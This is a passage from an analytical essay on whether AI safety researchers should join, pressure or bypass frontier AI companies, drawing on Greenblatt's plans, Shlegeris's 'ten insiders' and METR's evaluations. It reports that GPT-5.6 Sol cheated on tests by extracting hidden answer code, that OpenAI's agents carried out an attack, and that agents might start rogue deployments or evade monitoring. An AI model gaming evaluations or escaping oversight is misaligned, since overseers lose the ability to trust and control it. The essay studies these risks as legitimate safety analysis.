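| Is it committed? | Engagement, because the company will use what its researchers find | Outside pressure or government |
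| Can its methods work if it follows them faithfully? | Engagement, to help carry them out | Independent research into other methods |
| Is alignment easy enough to solve in the time available? | Engagement or pressure, because ordinary care may be enough | Government, because only governments can delay everyone |
| Can insiders change what it does? | Engagement, even if its leaders are not committed | Work from outside |
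| Do outside costs change what it does? | Pressure | Engagement if it is committed, government if it is not |
| Is it more careful than its rivals? | Engagement, or rules that bind every company | Pressure aimed at this company |

A company can have a working safety method and still not use it. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say companies have often not deployed safeguards on their internal use of models (reported in Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). More research would do little about that. Someone, such as a stubborn insider or an auditor with real powers, has to insist that the company use the safeguards it already has.

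A company can also use its method conscientiously and still fail. In one approach described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers would audit a model several times during training, using many techniques in parallel. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would look quickly for a rough cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They would repeat this until the model seemed well aligned. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why the problem looked intractable. The approach depends on audits that catch misaligned models, because the researchers would count a misaligned model as a success if it were clever enough to pass. Someone who trusts the audits has a good reason to help with them, while someone who does not should seek other methods or more time.

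The difficulty of alignment is a fact about the world, not about any one company. *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026) puts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on one side and almost everyone who works on or studies large language models on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares expect continued progress to lead straight to a superintelligence that schemes against people, unless somebody first invents a breakthrough technique. Some people on the other side are also very worried about scheming. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the company most committed to safety would fail much as the least committed one would, so differences in commitment would hardly matter except where they affected how willing a company was to stop.

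*PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* (Nguyen and peterbarnett, 2026) distinguishes making current models behave well from more ambitious work on alignment. It notes that many people hope the first will lead to the second, with well-behaved models helping to align their successors. Whether that hope is reasonable probably matters more to the choice of strategy than how well current models behave.

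The best strategy depends on how much each option would reduce the probability of catastrophe, not just on how high that probability is. A commenter on *Seth Herd's Shortform* argued that somebody could think the risk low or moderate and still want government intervention, because ending the race would make it lower still. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks a treaty would cut it to 5 has more reason to campaign for one than someone who puts it at 80 percent and thinks a treaty would cut it to 78.

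Beliefs about insiders are hard to form because a company is not a single actor. NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which relays an Axios story of November 2026, describes staff at both companies who fear that new internal models are too powerful to use safely and who accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety. In early October, Curi's (2026) *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* had described elite researchers as reshaping both companies. Both accounts can be true, since researchers may have a lot of influence over what they study and much less over release dates. An outsider should therefore judge the commitment to safety of the particular people who would make the decision in question.

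Outside pressure can work through the same employees. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks companies respond to criticism partly because they fear losing staff who decide they work for the bad guys. If so, criticism that researchers find unfair will have less effect than criticism they half agree with.

The comparison with rivals matters most when a company says it would be more careful if others were. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside its competitors. The same report lists several obstacles: OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, the companies feared that agreeing to slow down would cause antitrust trouble, and Chinese start-ups had competitive models. Protesting outside OpenAI's office or going to work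 there would not remove these obstacles. The US government, however, could permit companies to coordinate and could require all the American ones to slow down at once. People who believe Altman therefore have a strong reason to lobby the government.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has divided the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls this division counterproductive. The division also combines several separate beliefs. For example, a researcher may oppose the race, expect to lose the argument, and take a job at a frontier company because they think insiders can limit the damage.

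### A model with invented numbers

We can combine these beliefs with simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a company is committed. Each option has two scores for how much good a person would do by choosing it, one if the company is committed and one if it isn't. The scale is arbitrary, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Option | Payoff if committed | Payoff if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
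| Engagement | 10 | −2 | 12p − 2 |
| Outside pressure | 7 | 2 | 5p + 2 |
| Working through government | 3 | 4 | 4 − p |

Engagement does the most good at a committed company, which acts on what its researchers find. At an uncommitted company it does slight harm, because the researcher mainly improves the company's product and reputation. Pressure also works better on a committed company, because its leaders can use outside criticism to win arguments with investors, while an uncommitted company may respond only with public relations. Law does a little more good with an uncommitted company, because a committed one would have done much of what the law requires anyway.

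The expected value of each option is the sum of its two payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For engagement this is 10p − 2(1 − p), or 12p − 2. For pressure it is 5p + 2, and for working through government it is 4 − p. Government and pressure are equally good at p = 0.33, and pressure and engagement are equally good at p = 0.57. Working through government is therefore best below 0.33, pressure is best between 0.33 and 0.57, and engagement is best above 0.57.

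In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the outsider ended with a probability of 0.60 if the company had paused freely and about 0.38 if it had paused under public investigation. With these payoffs, engagement is the better strategy in the first case and pressure is better in the second.

### Changing one payoff at a time

The thresholds depend on the payoffs, and each of the other beliefs can change a payoff. Each row of the table changes only one number.

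| Belief | Change | Government best | Pressure best | Engagement best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | none | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.57 | above 0.57 |
| Insiders do good even at an uncommitted company | engagement, −2 to 3 | below 0.125 | never | above 0.125 |
| Pressure moves uncommitted companies too | pressure, 2 to 5 | never | below 0.70 | above 0.70 |
| The company's methods mostly fail | engagement, 10 to 6 | below 0.33 | above 0.33 | never |
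| Pressure on a committed company helps a careless rival | pressure, 7 to 4 | below 0.46 | never | above 0.46 |
| Governments have become readier to act | government, 4 to 6 | below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.57 | above 0.57 |

Beliefs about how much insiders can do at an uncommitted company change the best strategy most. *Ten people on the inside* argues that even ten thoughtful employees could substantially reduce the risk from a careless developer. Someone who accepts that should take a job at an AI company unless they are almost sure the company is uncommitted, and even then government is the only alternative worth considering.

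If pressure also works on uncommitted companies, it becomes the best choice up to 0.70. If the company's methods mostly fail, engagement is never best, even for someone certain that the company is committed, because engagement is then worth 6 and pressure is worth 7. This last result is a little artificial, because a company with bad methods may also gain less from pressure, unless the pressure makes it change those methods or stop using them.

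Two people can therefore agree on p and still choose different strategies. Suppose both put it at 0.50. One thinks insiders at an uncommitted company do no good or even cause harm, so they value engagement at 4 and pressure at 4.5, and choose pressure. The other thinks insiders can do good there, so they value engagement at 6.5 and choose it. Arguing about the company's sincerity wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about what insiders can achieve at an uncommitted company.

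People who disagree about p can also share the same best strategy. If insiders do good everywhere, someone who puts p at 0.20 and someone who puts it at 0.90 should both engage. Much of the dispute about whether Anthropic is sincere may therefore have little effect on what people should do, at least among those who agree about how useful its insiders are.

### What better information is worth

Suppose p is 0.6. Engagement is the best choice and is worth 5.2. Now suppose the person could learn the truth before choosing. With probability 0.6 the company would turn out to be committed, and they would engage and get 10. With probability 0.4 it would not be, and they would work through government and get 4:

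(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 4) = 7.6

Complete information is therefore worth up to 2.4, nearly half the value of the best uninformed choice. It is worth most to people near the point where they would switch strategy. At p = 0.57 it would be worth about 2.6, but at p = 0.90 only 0.6, because someone that confident will usually engage and be right.

Real evidence is never complete. In the earlier example, a committed company made a voluntary, costly pause with probability 0.6 and an uncommitted one did so with probability 0.2. Starting from p = 0.6, a pause would raise the probability of commitment to 0.82, while no pause would lower it to 0.43 and the person would switch to outside pressure. Waiting to see what the company does has an expected value of 5.76, which is 0.56 more than choosing now. If the company were under investigation, so that an uncommitted one would pause with probability 0.5,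 waiting would gain only 0.08. Waiting is therefore worth much more when the evidence is good than when nearly any company would act the same way.

Someone who does nothing for a year while an evaluator finishes a report may lose more from the delay than they gain from the report. They can often avoid this by starting with an option that is easy to reverse. For many researchers that means an outside project, since a job at an AI company may come with equity and a contract that restrict what they can say after leaving.

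These gains are for one person making one choice, but thousands of people and several large funders face similar choices about the same few companies. All of them can learn from a published audit, while only the company and perhaps a regulator can learn from a confidential one. The redactions in METR's and Redwood's work at OpenAI therefore hurt even people who would never have read the full 61 pages, because somebody else would have read them and passed on what mattered.

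### What the model leaves out

The most obvious simplification is considering only one company. A person may put p at 0.7 for one company and 0.1 for another. With the original payoffs, they should engage with the first and work through government on the second. This mixture of friendliness and hostility follows from the arithmetic, though critics sometimes treat it as hypocrisy. The calculation is harder when companies affect one another. One company's safety research may help the rest, and so may its discoveries that make models more capable. Scott Alexander's comparison between OpenAI in 2040 and Facebook in 2044 was about this kind of effect, and the row on careless rivals covers only a small part of it.

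Another assumption in the model is that the hundredth person to choose an option does as much good as the first. At p = 0.6, engagement beats pressure by only 0.2. If the value of engagement fell by 4 percent as more people joined, pressure would become the better choice for the next person. *Have we already lost?* claims that Anthropic employs more than half of the field's talent. That may be exaggerated, but if it is even roughly true, the value of adding another person there has probably fallen a long way.

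A field can therefore sensibly follow several strategies at once, even when each member follows only one. Holden Karnofsky recommended something like this in 2023 in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*. He listed alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful AI projects, and information security, and thought any and all of them could improve the odds. He acknowledged that the AI projects were highly controversial and that many of his readers assumed they did net harm.

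Finally, the model assumes each person chooses one option, although many do some of each. *Let's have more partial insiders* breaks insider status into parts that a person can have separately. A non-employee might run experiments on unreleased models, know what a company plans to train next, or have access to its chief executive. Employees also have burdens that a visiting researcher can avoid, including equity, secrecy agreements and the awkwardness of criticising friends.

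The writer suggests gaining such access through small joint projects, good security and a reputation for expertise and integrity, and deliberately doesn't suggest giving up criticism. The writer thinks people overestimate how much open criticism blocks access, and that the freedom to criticise may be the main advantage a partial insider has over an employee. This is one person's impression, and it is hard to check because no company publishes a list of the people it has turned away. If it is right, the choice between engagement and pressure is less stark than in the model.

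### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

The model starts from one company's commitment, while *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) starts from political will, meaning how far governments and companies are prepared to go to reduce the risk of misaligned AI. It describes a plan for each level of political will and adds a Plan E for when there is almost none.

| Plan | Who acts | What they can do |
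|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Spend about 10 years on extensive safety work while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | Secure 1 to 3 years of lead time for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spend its own lead of 2 to 9 months on misalignment, then hand over to AI systems in a hurry |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly unwilling | Use limited computing power to reduce risks, get research out of the models and prepare for a handover that is plausibly safe |
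| E | Almost nobody | Try to increase political will |

The handover in Plans C and D is the point when people let AI systems take charge of further work, including aligning their successors. It is dangerous because people would have to trust systems whose work they could no longer check properly. Under Plan C, people would have a few months to decide whether to trust these systems.

Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, estimates that the chance of an AI takeover ranges from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. That is a good reason to take him seriously about what AI systems will soon be able to do. It is weaker evidence for his takeover estimates, because the contest tested predictions that could be checked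 within a year. Still, the gap between 7 and 75 percent is large enough that both figures could be badly wrong without changing their order.

Although Plan A is much safer, Greenblatt concludes that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of the companies' leaders and staff. This makes sense once we consider how much people can change. If a campaign raised the chance of Plan A by one percentage point and lowered the chance of Plan E by the same amount, the overall risk would fall by 0.68 points on his figures. If instead Plan D had a 50 percent chance of happening and new safety techniques cut the risk there by 2 points, the overall risk would fall by 1 point. The campaign's effect and all the numbers for Plan D are invented, and the campaign would reduce risk more if it moved the odds by two points instead of one. Someone who disagrees with Greenblatt's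 conclusion should probably start with how easily political will can change, because a small disagreement there affects the result most.

There is some evidence that it has grown. In their July letter, employees of frontier companies asked the US government to back an international effort. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They asked for tools that could slow development, which is less than agreeing to slow down.

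Anthropic has also been less keen on restraint in private, if Wiblin's account of a leaked draft is accurate. He says the company circulated a federal bill under which the government could halt a training run only by proving to a single court in Washington both that a risk was imminent and how the catastrophe would happen. The court's order would expire after 45 days. That standard would make it hard for the government to carry out Plan B.

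Some confusion comes from a second document called Plan A. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without fearing that the other will race ahead. Greenblatt is one of the scenario's six named authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. This doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind about where most people should work. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast, and someone can think a treaty is the best outcome, help design one, and still expect to need Plan D.

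### Reasonable and unreasonable companies

An essay posted online in mid-2026 applies Greenblatt's plan letters to individual companies and asks what outsiders should do about each kind. Greenblatt used the letters for the situation at whichever company is in the lead, and the writer admits to changing their meaning slightly. The essay calls a company reasonable if it broadly shares the writer's view of the risks and makes good choices, though it still has investors and ordinary human failings. This combines two of the beliefs in the first table, commitment and a sound grasp of the problem. A Plan D company will not take reasonable precautions by default, but has 10 to 30 safety-minded insiders who control about 3 percent of its computing power. Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* thought that share was much too high. A Plan E company has no such insiders and dismisses catastrophic risk.

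The writer mostly advises joining a reasonable company, guessing that insiders are 3 to 100 times as productive as outsiders at reducing the risks from that company's models, because insiders have more computing power, better models and unpublished results. Outsiders could still do work that AI systems cannot yet automate, such as conceptual research. They might also repeat some of the company's experiments, in case an AI system or a disloyal employee has sabotaged the originals.

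Outsiders could invent safety techniques and pass them to the insiders at a Plan D company, who will be too busy implementing techniques to develop new ones. The writer is lukewarm about this and thinks outsiders who want to do technical work should probably join those insiders or go to a more reasonable company.

The stronger argument for staying outside is that outsiders are freer to be adversarial. A company has leverage over its employees through their jobs, equity and signed agreements, and the public is less likely to believe employees. Outsiders can demonstrate dangerous capabilities, publish independent risk assessments and attack weak arguments that a model is safe. The writer gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, which companies arguably took seriously because outside researchers kept producing embarrassing ones. But insiders are better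 placed to explain the risks to the company's leaders. The writer would like insiders to persuade management while outsiders talk to policymakers and the public.

Outsiders could also try to slow down unreasonable companies by supporting obstacles that a company can clear only by behaving well. Careful companies would gain ground on careless ones, and some careless ones might become more careful to keep up. General pressure on the industry, by contrast, may fall hardest on the companies that care most about criticism.

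The writer has little hope for a Plan E company. Outsiders could try to make the rest of the world harder to attack, but they might have to defend it against a superintelligence without having one themselves. They could develop safer training methods that also work better commercially, though the company would probably be ahead of them technically. Lawsuits are promising but perhaps too slow. Outsiders should also try to talk to the company's leaders directly, because nobody inside will. The writer thinks that if such a company were terrible enough, it might even be worth helping a more reasonable rival develop AI faster. Anthropic began as a rival of this kind. Anyone who does this needs to be very confident that the rival is better, since a mistake would speed up the race for no benefit.

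The writer attributes 33% of the importance of outsiders to work on Plan D companies, 11% to work on Plan E companies, and only 4% to reducing the risks from reasonable companies. The writer says the exact numbers are mostly "vibes". They are still useful as a rough ranking, which puts the most weight on Plan D companies, where the leaders are careless and a few staff are worried.

The distinction between Plan D and Plan E also improves the payoff model, which treats all uncommitted companies alike. Suppose engagement is worth 3 at a Plan D company, where a newcomer has allies, and −2 at a Plan E company. If 60 percent of uncommitted companies are Plan D companies, engagement at an uncommitted company is worth 1 on average. Engagement is then the best choice when p is above 0.30, instead of 0.57. A job applicant who can't tell whether a company's leaders are committed may find it easier to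 find out whether the company has a safety team that anybody listens to, which could matter nearly as much.

Taking a job at a frontier company can also rule out a later role. A government that took AI risk seriously, as in Plan B, would need people to audit models, write standards and check companies' claims. The writer thinks neutral bodies should do this work, and warns that even a former connection with a frontier company might disqualify someone. A researcher who expects Plan C or D has little reason to worry about that, but one who expects governments to step in within a few years might do more good by staying out of the companies, even if every company were committed.

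## When does working for or with a company reduce risk?

Researchers outside the companies remain neutral but have less contact with the models that matter most. Employees have access to better models, more computing power and a shorter route from an idea to its use. If an outsider invents a better way to monitor AI agents, it doesn't improve safety until someone at a company reads about it, believes it works and persuades colleagues to install it. An employee can build the monitor for the system it will monitor, and has a manager whose job includes arguing for it. Employees may also influence a release decision, or warn the public with knowledge that outsiders lack.

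Safety work at an AI company can also do harm. It can help the company sell its products, and the usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Many researchers count it as an alignment technique, but it also turned language models into marketable chatbots. An employee with a good reputation can make a company look more responsible than it is. Confidentiality agreements and loyalty to colleagues discourage employees from criticizing the company, and pay and company culture may slowly change what they believe.

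### The case against joining

In an essay for software engineers, one writer always answers "No" to those who ask whether to work at a frontier AI company. The writer argues that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none is on track to align it. In the writer's view, applicants who intend to do only safety work misunderstand the danger, because most safety work at the companies either helps them continue scaling up their models or gives them an excuse to. The writer would judge a company by whether it could notice that its safety efforts were failing and then stop, and thinks every major company fails that test.

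The essay is strongest on whistleblowing, which many people give as a reason for having worried staff inside companies. Companies will keep their most important secrets among senior researchers, so a newcomer is unlikely to learn of a danger before the worried people who are already there. A company can also move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work, so each person gets only one chance and may wait too long for the right moment. There may also never be a single event that outsiders would recognise as proof.

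The events of 2026 weaken this last point. Outsiders could easily understand the Hugging Face attack, and a collective warning such as the employees' letter in July doesn't depend on one person's access or timing. OpenAI also stopped some training and shelved a model when things went wrong, which is more than the essay would lead us to expect, though it resumed the training and soon released a successor.

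The essay's argument about influence is narrower than its conclusion. It argues that nobody entering the field now could slow the development of superhuman AI from inside a company, because the most reckless company sets the pace. That is probably right about almost any individual. But a researcher who doesn't slow development might still build a monitor that catches a model misbehaving, and the essay does little to show that such work is useless.

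*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* gives four reasons against taking even a safety job. One is that safety researchers cannot catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. If true, this counts against technical safety research anywhere, including at a non-profit. Another is that safety findings help companies build better products and give other researchers ideas for new capabilities.

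The other two reasons apply specifically to employees. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work, and a company can use its safety staff to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. The writer's only evidence of reassignments is a rumour about Google that they could not confirm. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, has slightly better evidence. The non-profit's staff have heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for different ones.

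A commenter on the essay gave the standard reply that if a safety-minded applicant refuses the job, somebody less skilled and less worried will take it. The company would still present itself as safe, but fewer of its staff would argue for caution. The commenter would even favour taking jobs that improve AI capabilities, because safety staff may not see everything a company is developing and because colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a worried safety researcher.

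The essay's writer answered that this treats a collective decision as an individual one. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups all stopped recommending these jobs, they would also be telling a whole community that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. Both sides may be right. One person's refusal has little effect on a company's reputation. A coordinated refusal could damage it, but only if enough people took part, and someone deciding whether to accept a job next month cannot assume that they will.

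80,000 Hours is also skeptical of the argument that someone else would do the same work anyway. A company offers someone a job because it expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. So a person who does harmful work at a frontier company probably adds to the harm, and by the same reasoning a good safety researcher adds something to the company's safety work.

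### Which jobs, at which companies?

80,000 Hours first published its guide in June 2023 and last revised it substantially in August 2024, drawing on three surveys of people it considers experts. Its recommendation is "it's complicated", mostly because the answer depends on the type of job. It favours technical safety research, some governance work, designing policies for releasing models safely, and information security, such as preventing model theft. 80,000 Hours thinks people in these jobs can reduce risk even if their employer is making the world more dangerous overall.

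The guide recommends avoiding most other jobs, including improving models, marketing, fundraising, sales and operations, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to feel very good about helping them succeed. An opinion of the company therefore matters much more for some applicants than for others. According to the guide, securing powerful systems is probably beneficial however irresponsible the company is, but communications work probably is not.

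In reply to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a representative of the guide said that even non-safety jobs could be the best step for some readers. The guide's current advice is more guarded. It now advises caution about taking a slightly harmful job to gain skills for a better one later, though it doesn't rule this out. The guide also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. That is a reason to check its arguments with some care, but not to reject them.

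The guide says that work after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning, is less likely to speed up transformative AI than building larger models, but this is now out of date. Reinforcement learning usually comes after initial training, and it had become important to OpenAI by the summer of 2026, when the company put its "largest planned run" of it on hold. An engineer who relied on the guide's distinction could now end up doing the work it warns against.

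### Joining despite serious doubts

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design the document that describes how its model, Claude, should think and behave. Carlsmith is a philosopher who had spent nearly seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy. He put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and said that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

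Carlsmith described the best available plan as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. People would be lucky if they could align superintelligence without a rapid scientific advance. Otherwise, they would have to rely on weaker AI systems whose work is hard to check and that might be undermining them, in a field where the worst failures leave no chance to try again. He thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to proceed.

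He still thought the job might be the best way he could help. The main objection to his role was that most of the danger comes from systems that disobey their instructions, so better instructions would achieve little. He gave this some weight, but he thought some systems might cause a catastrophe while following their instructions, and he expected the content of the instructions to affect how well training could make a model obey them. He also wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about.

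Carlsmith separated the question of whether Anthropic does more good than harm from the question of whether he should work there, which critics of the companies often combine. He tentatively thought Anthropic did more good than harm, mainly because a frontier company can do useful things that others cannot, such as setting a good example in testing for danger or sharing credible evidence of it. He thought he could be right to work there even if Anthropic did more harm than good, provided his own work helped. He knew safety researchers at companies he considered much worse and thought they were right to be there.

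This reasoning is sound for one person, but it leaves out the effect of hundreds of people following it. Carlsmith conceded that Anthropic was already attracting too much of the field's talent, which risked groupthink and made people less likely to criticise the company. He answered that this particular job suited him better at Anthropic than anywhere else, and that he was otherwise "biting the bullet". A researcher whose work would be nearly as useful at a non-profit could not give the same answer.

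He also negotiated his freedom to write before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He said that if he couldn't write as he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. His essay probably reduced one harm of joining, which is lending the company credibility, because nobody who reads it could mistake his move for an endorsement. Few new employees publish anything similar, so most lend the company more credibility than they intend.

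Carlsmith thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the AI race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would if it had to. A reader asked what conditions would make this right, and whether investors would respond by replacing the chief executive. The reader understood that, as of November 2024, a trust set up to protect the company's mission controlled three of its five board seats, but that a large enough majority of voting shareholders could change this. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in 2026 makes the question more urgent. An employee who would stay only at a company able to stop would need to know who could overrule its leaders.

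### Ten worried people at a careless company

Carlsmith chose the company he trusted most. In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had argued that some people should consider the opposite. In *Ten people on the inside*, he distinguishes four situations:

- **Safety cases.** The company is so careful that, if every developer behaved the same way, the overall risk would be minimal. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean less than a 1 percent chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5 percent even if they try fairly hard to get round the safeguards. He doubts that competition will allow anyone to be this careful.
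- **A rushed but reasonable developer.** The company wants to be careful but is in too much of a hurry to do it well.
- **A rushed and unreasonable developer.** The company is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- **Existential war.** The developer is fighting an enemy and would regard defeat as no better than an AI takeover, so it accepts far more risk.

The essay is about the third situation, in which the company occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, perhaps least of all the possibility of a model scheming against it. Ten of its employees do take misalignment seriously. They can continue only as long as the company finds it less trouble to tolerate them than to fire them. Their one advantage is that the company, like many start-ups, lets staff choose their own work.

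The ten could collect concrete evidence of danger to persuade others, implement safety measures, or do alignment research to produce a model that people could more safely trust with further work. Shlegeris focuses on the safety measures, which would have to be inexpensive and easy for everyone else to comply with. If a measure slowed down another team, the company would remove it. He therefore favours control techniques, which limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, especially those whose complicated parts a single team can handle.

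People elsewhere could help, and they will far outnumber the ten. If one careless company is clearly ahead, he suggests that more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt, even over reducing the risks from their own models. If several companies are roughly level and only some are careless, the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company, while people at the more responsible companies do the research that everyone shares.

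Shlegeris thinks ten such people are much better than none. In the discussion under the essay, he said he usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where many people would already try to use reasonable safety techniques, so one more would add much less. Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that other companies could use.

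### What could the ten get done?

The most damaging replies came from people who work at frontier companies. Shah, of Google DeepMind, wrote that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making someone else's work harder. He thought Shlegeris had vastly underestimated how complex the companies' systems are and how many constraints their builders face. An Anthropic employee agreed, saying that engineers get something barely working and move on to the next task, so any change must bring a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

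Shah allowed one exception. The ten could monitor the company's own use of its models by reviewing AI agents' actions afterward instead of delaying the agents while they worked. He expected even this to inconvenience some people, but thought the ten could manage it, especially if the reviews also produced something the company wanted.

Shlegeris and Shah also disagreed about how much of the company's computing power the ten-person safety team would control. Shlegeris had imagined 3 percent. The commenter who had persuaded him of this figure explained that ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would suggest 1 percent, but that the team might get more because some of its projects would be easy to justify on other grounds. Shah also started from 1 percent but suggested about 0.3 percent, reasoning that such a team needs less computing power than one building new models and that the company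 presumably considers its work less useful than everyone else's.

The Anthropic employee added that 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team and failed to deliver. OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power as of mid-2023, so 3 percent of the current total is more if that total has since grown about sevenfold. A company that didn't care about misalignment would be unlikely to give that much to people who did. But Shah didn't think the disagreement mattered much, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3 percent.

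The choice of people matters more. Shah doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, and the reply conceded that some of them would need political skill that is unusual in the field. Other commenters pointed out that a company might isolate its teams from one another, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment on the grounds that they cause trouble, or move its most important project to a small trusted group. Shah said that information already spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless somebody works hard to share it.

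The experience of people who have already left is also evidence. Shlegeris said most of those he had talked to found their company very unpleasant, expected to do better research elsewhere, and had not resigned mainly in protest. A commenter concluded that people who knew the company from inside had judged that they could not do much good there, which would weaken Shlegeris's argument. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those who found useful work and stayed have less reason to discuss it in public.

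What happened at OpenAI in 2026 supports Shlegeris on one point. Monitoring after the fact was the job even Shah thought feasible, and that summer the visiting researchers from METR and Redwood found serious gaps in the company's monitoring. Employees could have looked for the same gaps without asking anyone to redesign a product. However, OpenAI missed these gaps with far more than ten people working on safety, so ten people with 0.3 percent of the computing power would miss more.

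### Working with a company without joining it

Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, became a partial insider at Anthropic. He worked there as a contractor to study whether its model Claude 3 Opus would scheme. He had done most of the project at Redwood, and employee-level access let him redo some experiments in simpler and better ways. He asked Anthropic to pay him as little as possible. His contract required him to keep confidential information secret indefinitely, but it didn't forbid him from criticising the company. It also mentioned a federal law that protects people who report suspected crimes in confidence to a government official or a lawyer.

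Greenblatt thought this kind of arrangement could avoid many conflicts of interest, but a commenter objected that anyone who wants access again has a reason to criticise the company less, whether or not they are on its payroll. Greenblatt accepted that this is a problem for all research that depends on access. It is most serious for an evaluator, whose findings may show the public that a model is dangerous.

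METR is the best example of an outside group that works with companies. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for assessing risk, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. The same page shows which of its evaluations were partnerships and which had no company involvement, such as those of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. METR could therefore keep doing evaluations without the companies' help, but only of models already available to the public.

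METR's most ambitious joint project so far ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. Outsiders could not have established this from published documents.

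In return, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published after it sent each of them a private report, according to METR's own thread, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers who cannot see the missing evidence at least learn whether the evaluator thinks it matters.

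OpenAI has had firmer control over METR's evaluations of particular models. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR (2026) says both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

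There is no sign that OpenAI has abused this right. After METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had left out: details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of this had affected the conclusions. But an informal understanding depends on the company's goodwill, so it protects an evaluator least at a company that people have good reason to distrust, where an honest evaluation would be most valuable.

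The June evaluation also shows why evaluators accept such terms. METR tried to estimate the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable, but an evaluator who missed the cheating would have published the highest one. When METR evaluated GPT-5, access to the model's reasoning helped it detect many such cases, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

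Even so, METR's access was too limited to establish how reliable OpenAI's monitoring was, the question that mattered most a few weeks later. METR was reassured that OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring had caught incidents of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol and that the company had reported them. But in July OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. METR had warned that a future model might learn to evade monitoring, and that ruling this out would take deep access to internal systems, not just an ordinary test before release. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood that kind of access only after the attack.

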